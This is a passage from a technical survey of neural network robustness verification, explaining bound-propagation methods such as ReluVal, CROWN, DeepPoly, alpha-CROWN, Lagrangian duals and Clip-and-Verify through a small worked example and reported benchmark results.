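A linear bound also gives more information than its maximum. On the square, y ≤ x1 + 2 does not prove y ≤ 2.5 everywhere, but it does wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, which is three quarters of the square. On the remaining strip, a new pass gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which matches the zonotope's bound of 2.4 there. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) uses DeepPoly's linear bounds in this way to compute sets of inputs whose outputs are guaranteed to be acceptable.

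### From symbolic intervals to CROWN

Keeping bounds as formulas in the inputs predates the two-line relaxation. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which stores a lower and an upper formula for each neuron. In the paper's example, input x is in [4, 6] and input y is in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output subtracts the second value from the first. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Both neurons are always on, so ReluVal can subtract the formulas, which gives x + 2y and the exact range [6, 16].

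At an unstable neuron, however, ReluVal drops the formula and continues with the interval [0, u]. Both neurons of the small network are unstable, so ReluVal's bounds are [0, 4], the same as IBP's. ReluVal then relies on splitting the input region to tighten these bounds. Wang and colleagues measured 85.67% less overestimation than with plain intervals, but much of that gain disappears when many neurons are unstable over the input region.

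The same group's next verifier, Neurify, also keeps a formula at unstable neurons (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*). It multiplies the lower formula by u/(u − l), and subtracts l from the upper formula before multiplying it by the same factor. This reduces the largest possible error at one neuron from u to −ul/(u − l), or from 2 to 1 for the neurons in the small network. On average, the change removed 59.64% more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. Neurify then splits the unstable neurons that most affect the output and passes the resulting cases to a linear solver.

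Fast-Lin, which appeared the same year in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l) and substitutes backwards. Because the slopes are equal, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants, so a single backward pass computes both. The two lines are also the edges of the zonotope's band. The sign of a coefficient determines whether the zonotope's new noise symbol is 1 or −1, just as it determines whether Fast-Lin uses the upper or lower line. The two methods therefore compute the same bounds for a ReLU network over a box, although the zonotope stores a generator for each unstable neuron and Fast-Lin does not.

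Weng and colleagues evaluated their bounds by the certified radius, the largest ε at which the method proves that a rival class cannot win. They found it by binary search, because l and u change with ε. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin's average certified radius in the ∞-norm was 0.0309, while the true radius, computed by the exact solver Reluplex, was 0.0777. Linear programming over the full triangles reached only 0.0319, so giving up one edge of each triangle accounts for very little of the gap on that network. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the linear program took 20.8 seconds per image. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds but certified a radius about 9% smaller.

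They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of 0.99·ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons, when input changes are measured in the 1-norm.

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), removes the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Choosing each slope separately also lets it handle curved activations such as tanh. For ReLU, CROWN keeps the same upper line and chooses the lower line's slope α to minimize the area between that line and the graph. This area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest at one end of the range, at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller.

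On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, with 1,024 neurons per layer, this choice raised the average certified radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%. On a four-layer digit network, the gain in the same norm was 21%. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in these comparisons. Some extra time is expected because the upper and lower bounds no longer share their coefficients.

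Choosing α to minimize the area does not guarantee the best output bound. When u = |l|, as is the case for both neurons of the small network, every α gives the same area, and CROWN's rule sets α = 1.

| Method on the small network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal (interval at unstable neurons) | 0 | 4 | [0, 4] |
| Neurify and Fast-Lin (α = 1/2) | x1 | x1 + 2 | [−1, 3] |
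| CROWN's area rule (α = 1) | 2·x1 | x1 + 2 | [−2, 3] |
| Two lines with α = 0 | 0 | x1 + 2 | [0, 3] |

CROWN's lower bound is worse than Fast-Lin's here, even though CROWN allows every slope that Fast-Lin does. Later methods optimize α for the property being proved. No choice of α can improve the upper bound of 3, because it depends only on the upper lines.

### Why DeepPoly and CROWN agree

DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, came from abstract interpretation. Its abstract domain gives each neuron two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions, L and U, which bound the neuron from below and above. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) states that L and U may use only variables that come earlier in the network, and that every point that satisfies the linear constraints must also lie within the intervals [l,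 u].

The abstract transformer for a linear layer is exact because it sets both L and U to the layer's own formula. For an unstable ReLU, the transformer sets U to the upper line and L to αz, with α equal to 0 or 1. DeepPoly then computes l and u for the next layer by substitution, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes. To find l, it starts from L and replaces each neuron with that neuron's lower expression if the weight is nonnegative and its upper expression if the weight is negative, until only inputs remain. CROWN uses the same procedure to prove a theorem about explicit output bounds instead of defining an abstract transformer.

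The task is to minimize a linear function of the neurons subject to linear constraints. If all neurons before the last neuron h are fixed, the smallest value of c·h is c times h's lower line when c is positive and c times its upper line when c is negative. Substituting that line removes h without changing the minimum, and the same step then removes the neuron before it. This works only if the lower line is never above the upper line at a permitted point. The lines do cross outside [l, u], but DeepPoly requires all permitted points to lie within these intervals. Back-substitution therefore finds the exact minimum of the two-line relaxation when l and u come from the same procedure, and any remaining looseness comes from the lines.

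Weng and colleagues found a similar coincidence with Fast-Lin, their own method. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived bounds from the dual of the linear program, and a particular choice of dual variables produces the same layer-by-layer procedure.

The implementations differ slightly. According to *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification*, DeepPoly also computes bounds at the layers it passes on the way back to the input, while CROWN computes them only at the input. The author knows of no theory showing that the extra bounds help, although they have in some cases. They could help in the small network. If an implementation has recorded that h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], stopping at the hidden layer gives a lower bound of 0 on y, even if α = 1 would give −2 at the input. Keeping the best bound found along the way cannot give a looser result than using only the bound at the input.

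DeepPoly's developers and users have often presented it as an improvement on zonotopes, and *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as more precise. It tends to be, but not always. On the small network, the zonotope's lower bound of −1 is tighter than the −2 from two lines with α = 1.

### What the backward passes cost

The lines for each unstable neuron depend on its bounds l and u. In the first hidden layer, the formula for first-layer bounds gives l and u directly. In every later layer, CROWN and DeepPoly compute them by treating each neuron as an output and running a backward pass from it. They process the layers in order because a pass from layer 5, for example, needs the lines for layers 1 to 4.

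In a network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, a backward pass from a neuron in layer k starts with that neuron's weights as a row of coefficients and multiplies the row by k − 1 weight matrices. Computing lower bounds for every neuron in layers 2 to 6 takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15,000 such products, and bounding a single margin afterwards takes six more. Doubling the depth to twelve hidden layers raises the number for the hidden neurons to 66,000, more than four times as many. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time of O(m²n³).

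Convolutional layers reduce this computation because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. In an example from Singh and colleagues with two successive convolutions of three weights each, one output depends on three hidden neurons and five inputs, so its row of coefficients has only a few nonzero entries. GPU implementations store and multiply only these windows.

Forward mode avoids the repeated passes. It stores a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs for each neuron and computes the next layer's functions directly from them, as ReluVal and Neurify do. The work grows linearly with depth, but every function has one coefficient per input. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so forward mode multiplies each weight matrix by matrices with 3,072 columns. A backward pass for one margin multiplies only a single row by each weight matrix.

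Forward mode can also be looser because it chooses a line for each neuron without accounting for how later layers use that neuron. Suppose the small network has a second hidden layer with two neurons that both copy h1, and its output is one copy minus the other. With α = 0, forward mode records that each copy lies between 0 and (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, so it bounds the difference by 2. Back-substitution starts from the output coefficients 1 and −1, which sum to 0 at h1 before it chooses a line for h1. It therefore gives the exact answer, 0.

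Hybrid methods use a faster analysis for the hidden neurons and a backward pass only for the outputs. CROWN-IBP, which Xu and colleagues generalize under the name IBP+Backward, gets l and u from interval bound propagation. Forward+Backward gets them from forward mode. Both still benefit from cancellation in the final pass, but looser l and u make the lines looser.

Adding the neuron w = ReLU(y − 3.5) to the small network shows the difference. Its output is always 0 because y never exceeds 2. Full back-substitution gives y ≤ 3, so the neuron's input is at most −0.5, which proves that w = 0. IBP puts y in [0, 4], so the neuron appears unstable, with l = −3.5 and u = 0.5. CROWN-IBP therefore uses the upper line w ≤ 0.125·y, and its backward pass gives w ≤ 0.375, compared with w ≤ 0.5 from IBP alone.

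Xu and colleagues compared bound propagation modes on a sentiment-classification transformer trained without certification in mind, which had 82.0% accuracy on unmodified sentences. With one word replaced by a synonym, IBP certified 0.6% of test sentences, forward mode 60.6% and Forward+Backward 65.0%. None of these methods certified more than 0.6% for a recurrent network trained the same way. The differences shrink when training uses the bounds. For transformers trained to withstand up to six substitutions, certified accuracy at six was 76.6% with IBP training and 77.4% with IBP+Backward training.

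### Any computation graph

Until 2020, researchers derived and programmed these bounds separately for residual networks, recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers. Xu and colleagues then gave one algorithm for any computation graph, in which nodes are operations and arrows show which results each operation uses. They compare it to automatic differentiation, which computes gradients for any network a programmer can write. Each type of operation needs only one rule, which turns coefficients on its result into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. The rule for a linear layer multiplies the coefficients by the weights, and the rule for a ReLU uses each coefficient's sign to choose between the upper and lower bounding lines.

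The algorithm starts with a coefficient of 1 on the output and 0 on every other node. At each step, it takes a node, applies that node's rule, adds the resulting coefficients to those already on the node's inputs, and sets the node's own coefficient to 0. The weighted sum of the node values plus the accumulated constant remains a lower bound on the output throughout, and a second set of coefficients gives the upper bound in the same way. Once only the graph's inputs have nonzero coefficients, the bounds are linear in the inputs and can be concretized.

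The order in which the algorithm processes nodes matters when several later nodes use the same result, as in a residual network, where a layer's input is also added to its output. For each node, the algorithm counts how many of these later nodes it has yet to process, and it processes the node only when the count reaches zero. Contributions from different routes can then cancel before the algorithm chooses a line, and the algorithm visits each node only once, however many routes lead to it.

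Because concretization is a separate step, the input region can be any set over which a linear function is easy to minimize. For example, Xu and colleagues allow an adversary to replace up to a fixed number of words in a sentence with synonyms. Each word contributes separately to the linear bound, so they go through the sentence word by word and record the lowest total for each number of replacements so far. At each word, they compare keeping the original with using the synonym that has the lowest contribution. The lowest total at the end is the exact minimum of the linear function over all allowed sentences.

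Any input to the graph can vary, including the weights. Xu and colleagues bound how much a network's training loss can rise when its weights move by a small distance, which gives a provable measure of how flat the loss is around a solution. This requires a relaxation for products, since both the weights and the values they multiply are uncertain.

The loss itself can also be a node. CROWN-IBP training normally needs a lower bound on the margin for each class, so the work grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues instead run the backward pass from the loss, a single number, and prove that the result is at least as tight given the same margin bounds. On one network for small colour photographs, an epoch took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with CROWN-IBP and 33 with CROWN-IBP started from the loss. After training with this last method, 66.6% of test images were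 misclassified or could not be certified for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, compared with 69.6% after IBP training.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies LiRPA to systems in which a network controls a physical process, such as an aircraft, over many time steps. It joins one copy of the controller and one copy of the equations of motion for every step into a single graph. Linear bounds on the equations act as extra nodes, so a backward pass from the final state runs through both the physics and the controller to the initial state. This preserves relations between coordinates, such as position and speed, that enclosing the state in a box after each step would discard.

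## Can the relaxation be tuned to the property being proved?

CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope α of each lower line from the neuron's own bounds l and u, regardless of the property being proved. But the line h ≥ αz is sound for every α between 0 and 1, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound on a particular output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this by gradient ascent, a method later called α-CROWN.

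### Gradient ascent on the slopes

Back-substitution consists of matrix products, additions and sign checks, so the software that trains neural networks can compute how the final bound changes with each slope. At every step, α-CROWN computes a lower bound, moves each slope α in the direction that raises the bound, and clips α to [0, 1]. Every intermediate set of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as a bound proves the property.

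In the small network, the lower bound on y is the minimum of 2α·x1, which is −2α. CROWN's rule gives a starting value of α = 1. With a step size of 0.3, the first step moves α to 0.4. The second would move it to −0.2, so α is clipped to 0. The lower bound rises from −2 to −0.8 and then to 0, which is exact. The upper bound is 3 for every α.

The best slope depends on the property. For example, the property y ≥ x1 holds in the small network. Back-substitution gives y − x1 ≥ (2α − 1)·x1, whose minimum over the square is −|2α − 1|. Setting α = 1/2 gives 0 and proves the property, although α = 0 was best for bounding y alone. CROWN's area rule allows only 0 or 1 for each neuron, and all four combinations give a lower bound of −1.

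### The slopes as dual variables

With the triangle relaxation, finding a bound is a linear program, and its dual optimizes over ways to combine the constraints. Multiplying each inequality by a nonnegative weight and adding the results gives another valid inequality. If the weights make all the hidden neurons cancel, they form a feasible dual point, and the sum bounds the output in terms of the inputs. Every feasible dual point gives a valid bound, and the best one gives the exact optimum of the linear program.

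In the lower bound on y, each hidden neuron has coefficient 1, so the weights on its two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, must add up to 1. Weights of 1 − α and α, respectively, give h ≥ αz, so the slope α is the share of the weight that the dual puts on h ≥ z.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, showed that this dual has the form of a neural network that runs backwards. It starts from the negated output weights and multiplies by the transposed weight matrices. A value becomes 0 at a neuron that is always off and passes unchanged through one that is always on. At an unstable neuron, a positive value is multiplied by u/(u − l) and a negative one by α. For a network without biases and an input box centred on 0, the lower bound is −ε times the sum of the absolute values that reach the inputs, plus the sum of l times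 each positive value that leaves an unstable neuron.

To find a lower bound on y, the dual network starts at −1. Both hidden neurons receive −1 and pass on −α, so the inputs receive −2α and 0, and the bound is −2α. To find an upper bound on y, the dual network starts at +1 and computes a lower bound on −y. The hidden neurons pass on 1/2 each and the inputs receive 1 and 0, so the bound is −1 − 2·(1/2) − 2·(1/2) = −3, which means y ≤ 3. Back-substitution follows the same steps with the signs reversed.

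Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope that Fast-Lin also uses, instead of optimizing it. This choice makes the backward pass linear. Training with this bound produced a small convolutional digit classifier with a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1. Under attack, the classifier misclassified 4.11% of the test images, so the bound was fairly tight on this network.

### Relaxing the equations instead of the neurons

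In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) kept the true activation functions instead of starting from the triangles. They relaxed the equations that connect the layers, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation.

To bound y from above in this way, let z1 and z2 vary freely in [−2, 2], even if they do not match the inputs, and maximize

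ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − m(z1 − x1 − x2) − m(z2 − x1 + x2).

The number m is a multiplier. In any real run of the network, both bracketed terms are 0 and the expression equals y. Maximizing the expression over all real runs and some impossible ones therefore gives an upper bound on y for every m.

The maximum is easy to compute because each variable can be maximized separately. Each z appears only in ReLU(z) − mz, whose maximum for m between 0 and 1 is the larger of 2 − 2m and 2m. The inputs appear only in 2m·x1, whose maximum is 2m.

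| m | Each z term | Input term | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Setting m = 0 disconnects the layers and gives the IBP bound. The best multiplier, 1/2, is the slope of the triangle's upper line. To bound y from below, the method minimizes the same expression. The minimum of ReLU(z) − mz is 0 when m is between 0 and 1, so the bound is −2m and m equals α.

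A slope outside [0, 1] would make the lower line unsound, but a multiplier can take any value because the minimization over z corrects for it. With m = 1.5, for example, the lower bound is −5, which is valid but useless. The dual problem is also convex in the multipliers, so a subgradient method cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter's form lacks this convexity. The Dvijotham method also works for any activation function for which the one-variable problem can be solved, including sigmoid and tanh.

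Dvijotham and colleagues proved that keeping the exact ReLU gives no tighter bound than the triangle, even with the best multipliers, which give exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program. This is because the multipliers add only linear terms, and a linear function has the same maximum over the graph of ReLU as over the smallest convex set containing it, which is the triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, extended this equality to a broad class of activation functions.

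Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, divide the relaxed problem into pieces that are easy to solve and give each piece its own copy of the variables it uses. Multipliers ρ penalize disagreement between the copies. In the small network, one piece computes z1 and z2 from the inputs and the other applies the ReLUs to its own copies of them, so the calculation is the same as above with ρ in place of m. In deeper networks the two methods differ, and Bunel and colleagues prove that their bounds are at least as tight as those of earlier Lagrangian methods. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) derives the method from the convex hull of each activation function, so its optimum for ReLU is again that of the triangle program. Any advantage over the earlier dual must therefore come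 before the optimization converges, which matters in practice because verifiers usually stop early.

These duals let z1 and z2 vary independently. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes inside the decomposition to keep some of the relations between neurons. In the small network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The maximum of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) over the diamond is 2, the exact answer, even with m = 0. Maximizing over a zonotope is hard in general, so Jordan and colleagues relax that step too, and they report tighter bounds than linear programming in less time.

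### When tuned slopes match a linear program, and when they beat it

If the bounds l and u of every unstable neuron are fixed, the best lower bound achievable with slopes between 0 and 1 equals the optimum of the triangle linear program built from the same l and u. Gradient ascent may stop short of this value because the bound is not concave in the slopes when it contains products of slopes from different layers.

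The equality also fails once branch and bound splits neurons. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two neurons both compute x, with x in [−1, 1], and the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). In one of the four cases, the first neuron is off and the second is on. Only x = 0 satisfies both conditions, but back-substitution ignores them and bounds the output by −x over the whole interval, which gives a lower bound of −1. A linear program includes the conditions and would detect the conflict, so Xu and colleagues call a linear programming solver when their bounds stop improving or no neurons are left to split. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how the later β-CROWN instead adds a multiplier β for each split condition and optimizes it together with α.

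Salman and colleagues measured how much better slopes could help by solving a linear program for the bounds of every hidden neuron and for every margin. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.02, the linear programs lowered the certified error of a normally trained network from 35.11% to 26.41%. At ε = 0.1, they lowered it only from 18.32% to 17.24% for a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, and from 71.34% to 61.59% for one trained on adversarial examples. An exact solver showed that the true error of the adversarially trained network was at most 34.37%, so most of the gap between its certified and true error comes from the triangle relaxation.

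A linear program for the output alone is weaker than α-CROWN because it keeps the hidden neurons' bounds l and u fixed. α-CROWN computes l and u by back-substitution, as it does the output bound, so it can tune the slopes they depend on. For example, we can add a neuron w = ReLU(y + 1) to the small network and bound w − y from above. The true value is always 1 because y is never negative.

| How the bounds are computed | Range for y + 1 | Upper bound on w − y |
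|---|---|---|
| α = 1 everywhere | [−1, 4] | 2 |
| α tuned only in the final pass | [−1, 4] | 1.6 |
| Triangle linear program, hidden bounds fixed | [−1, 4] | 1.6 |
| α tuned in both passes | [1, 4] | 1 |

With α = 1, the lower bound on y is −2, so the new neuron appears unstable and gets the upper line w ≤ 0.8y + 1.6. Neither tuning the final pass nor solving the linear program can tighten this line. Lowering α to 0.75 in the first pass raises the lower bound on y to −0.5, and the final bound falls to 1.33. At α = 1/2 or below, the neuron is provably on and the final bound is exact. A linear program cannot achieve this in one solve, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear.

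Xu and colleagues observed this on a real network. A linear program using hidden bounds from untuned slopes was at first much tighter than back-substitution with those slopes, but tuning the slopes by gradient ascent soon gave a tighter bound than the linear program. A new linear program using the improved hidden bounds was slightly tighter still. But joint tuning cannot beat Salman and colleagues' full procedure, because that procedure finds the tightest triangle-based bounds for every neuron in turn.

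### Speed against linear programming solvers

Xu and colleagues compared complete verifiers on three convolutional networks for small colour photographs, with 3,172 (Base), 6,244 (Wide) and 3,756 (Deep) ReLUs. BaBSR solves a linear program for each branch-and-bound subproblem. A second verifier uses the same rule to choose which neuron to split, but runs Lagrangian decomposition on a graphics processor. The table gives the average time per property in seconds, with a limit of 3,600.

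| Network and difficulty | BaBSR (linear programs) | Lagrangian decomposition | Tuned slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522.5 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Base, medium | 1,335.4 | 51.9 | 42.0 |
| Base, hard | 2,875.2 | 628.0 | 633.9 |
| Wide | 3,325.7 | 510.6 | 375.2 |
| Deep | 2,855.2 | 230.1 | 81.6 |

BaBSR timed out on 54.0% of the properties of the Deep network, compared with 1.6% for tuned slopes. Because the time limit cuts off the slowest runs, the measured speedup over BaBSR understates the true one. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics processor, which handled up to 400 subproblems at once, but Xu and colleagues found that their method was still significantly faster than BaBSR on a single processor core.

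These results depended on tuning the slopes. With batches of subproblems but untuned slopes, the method took 587.1 seconds on the easy Base properties, longer than BaBSR. With tuned slopes and one subproblem at a time, it took 94.1 seconds. Tuning used 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each subproblem.

### Why verifiers rarely refresh the hidden bounds

Retuning the hidden bounds in every subproblem would give the tightest relaxation, but it takes a lot of computation. Gradient ascent repeats the hidden neurons' backward passes at every step, for every branch-and-bound subproblem. Wong and Kolter already found that the pre-activation bounds were the part of their method that scaled worst.

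*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all the hidden bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem, or nearly 28 hours for 10,000 subproblems processed one after another. Existing verifiers therefore compute the hidden bounds once, usually with α-CROWN, and afterwards optimize only the output bound. As a result, the relaxation in a small subproblem still uses l and u from the whole input region.

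### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden bounds without new backward passes. The initial pass already produced linear bounds on every hidden neuron in terms of the inputs, and these remain valid on any smaller part of the region. The method only has to repeat the last step, concretization. In the example above, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

The method finds smaller regions by reusing linear bounds the verifier has already computed. In the small network, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 leaves only the strip where x1 ≥ 0.5 unproved. Clipping the input box to that strip raises the lower bounds on z1 and z2 from −2 to −0.5, which tightens the upper lines enough to prove the property.

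When branch and bound splits neurons instead of inputs, the split gives a linear constraint on the inputs. If a case assumes z ≥ 0 and the stored upper bound on z is a·x + b, every input in that case must satisfy a·x + b ≥ 0.

One way Zhou and colleagues use these constraints is relaxed clipping, which replaces the input box with the smallest box that contains all of its points satisfying the constraint. A formula gives the new limit for each input, so no solver is needed, and the same smaller box improves the bounds of all the hidden neurons.

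Relaxed clipping gains nothing when the constraint cuts diagonally across the box. In the small network, the case z1 ≥ 0 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and the smallest box around the remaining inputs is still the full square. Complete clipping keeps the diagonal constraint and optimizes one neuron at a time. Suppose another neuron has the linear lower bound 2·x1 + x2, whose minimum over the square is −3. Subtracting β(x1 + x2) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise it where the constraint holds, so

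2·x1 + x2 ≥ (2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 ≥ −|2 − β| − |1 − β|.

Any β from 1 to 2 gives −1, the exact minimum under the constraint. The right-hand side changes slope only where a coefficient changes sign, here at β = 1 and β = 2, so the method can find the best β by sorting these points. With several constraints, it optimizes one multiplier at a time, and the bound is still sound if it stops early. Zhou and colleagues report 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, against 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi with a limit of 10 iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001. Complete clipping still takes longer than relaxed clipping, so when many neurons are unstable, the verifier applies complete clipping only to those that a heuristic ranks as likely to matter most.

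Zhou and colleagues added both methods to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 neural network verification competition. They tested it on three competition benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), acasxu (collision-avoidance networks) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). The relaxed version in the table clips after each split, so that both halves can use the parent's constraint.

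| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | seconds | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| lsnc | subproblems (millions) | 142.3 | 66.4 | 5.3 |
| acasxu | seconds | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| acasxu | subproblems (millions) | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| nn4sys | seconds | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |
| nn4sys | subproblems (millions) | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys it took 80% longer than no clipping. On lsnc, it reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%. Clipping proved one more acasxu property than the baseline and the same number on the other two benchmarks.

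The gains were larger on harder control problems. For a model of a quadrotor flying in two dimensions, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. Over a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, clipping let it prove a few more properties. Zhou and colleagues combined clipping with β-CROWN and with BICCOS, a verifier that adds further linear constraints to the relaxation. On a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, clipping raised the number proved from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS, out of at most 168 that could be proved. On a benchmark of larger photographs, the number rose from 135 to 140 with β-CROWN and from 138 to 144 with BICCOS, out of at most 157.

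## What can no neuron-by-neuron relaxation prove?

IBP, zonotopes, CROWN, tuned slopes and the dual methods differ in speed and precision, but they all replace each ReLU with a convex set that relates its output h only to its own input z. Salman and colleagues showed that this shared design limits how tight the bounds can be, and called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Later methods get past it by relaxing several neurons together, or one neuron together with all the inputs that feed it.

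### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues' full procedure is the strongest neuron-by-neuron method. It solves linear programs over the triangles for every hidden neuron and then for every margin. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU, so the procedure's bounds are at least as tight as those of any method that relaxes each neuron separately, including the dual methods.

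In the small network, this procedure gives an upper bound of 3 on y, while the true maximum is 2. No method in this family can prove that y is at most 2.5 without splitting the problem into cases. The polynomial zonotope proved it in one pass, and the barrier does not apply to it because a band around a parabola is not a convex set.

### How much the barrier matters in practice

Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The classifiers included fully connected networks with up to nine hidden layers of 500 neurons and convolutional networks of several widths and depths. Some were trained normally, some on adversarial examples, and some with Wong and Kolter's bounds.

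A network with 10,000 neurons requires solving roughly 10,000 programs per image. At about 10 seconds per program, ten images would take 11 days if the programs were solved one after another. The whole study involved solving around 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

The first experiment bounded the share of test digits that the network misclassifies under some change of at most ε per pixel. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and each verifier gives an upper bound. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so in some rows its figure is also only an upper bound.

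| Training and ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear programs | Fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1, one hidden layer | 11.51% | 30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |

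The first four rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the last is for a network with one hidden layer of 500. In the second row, the exact solver proved 88.62% of the images robust and the linear programs proved 76.71%. At least 11.9% of the images are therefore robust but cannot be proved so by any neuron-by-neuron relaxation. In the last row the figure is at least 29.3%. The gap in the last row comes entirely from relaxing the neurons one at a time, because bounds on a first hidden layer are exact.

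The second experiment searched for the largest certified ε on ten images from each dataset. On digits, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds. On photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the true radius may be smaller than the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. This experiment alone therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the looseness of the relaxation.

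The barrier matters less for networks trained to be easy to certify. In the fourth row, the best linear programs come within 0.32 percentage points of the exact answer. Salman and colleagues also point to IBP training, which gave state-of-the-art certified accuracy at the time even though IBP's bounds are much looser than the barrier allows on most networks.

### Relaxing two neurons together

A neuron-by-neuron relaxation loses the relations between neurons in the same layer. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains that each neuron's bounds assume a separate worst-case input. In the small network, the bounds on z1 and z2 therefore allow the unreachable pair (2, 2).

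One remedy is to relax both ReLUs at once, using the smallest convex set that contains every combination (z1, z2, h1, h2). Whether this helps depends on which pairs (z1, z2) the set has to cover. If it has to cover the whole box [−2, 2]², the joint relaxation gains nothing, because Salman and colleagues proved that the smallest convex set for a whole layer of ReLUs over a box is the individual triangles taken together.

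The point where the triangles reach y = 3 shows why. It has z1 = z2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, and it is a weighted average of three corners of the box:

| z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |

The ReLUs are computed correctly at each corner, so any convex set that covers the box must contain the average of these corners. But no input to the network produces any of them.

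The reachable pairs form the diamond that Jordan and colleagues' method uses, and h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 there. This inequality therefore holds throughout the smallest convex set that covers the diamond, and the bound on y is exactly 2.

The gain comes from using the relation between z1 and z2 before relaxing the ReLUs. The original linear program already implies z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and the point z1 = z2 = 1 satisfies this, so adding the constraint after the relaxation leaves the bound at 3. Adding it beforehand cuts the corner (2, 2) off the box, which alone lowers the bound to 2.

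### k-ReLU and PRIMA

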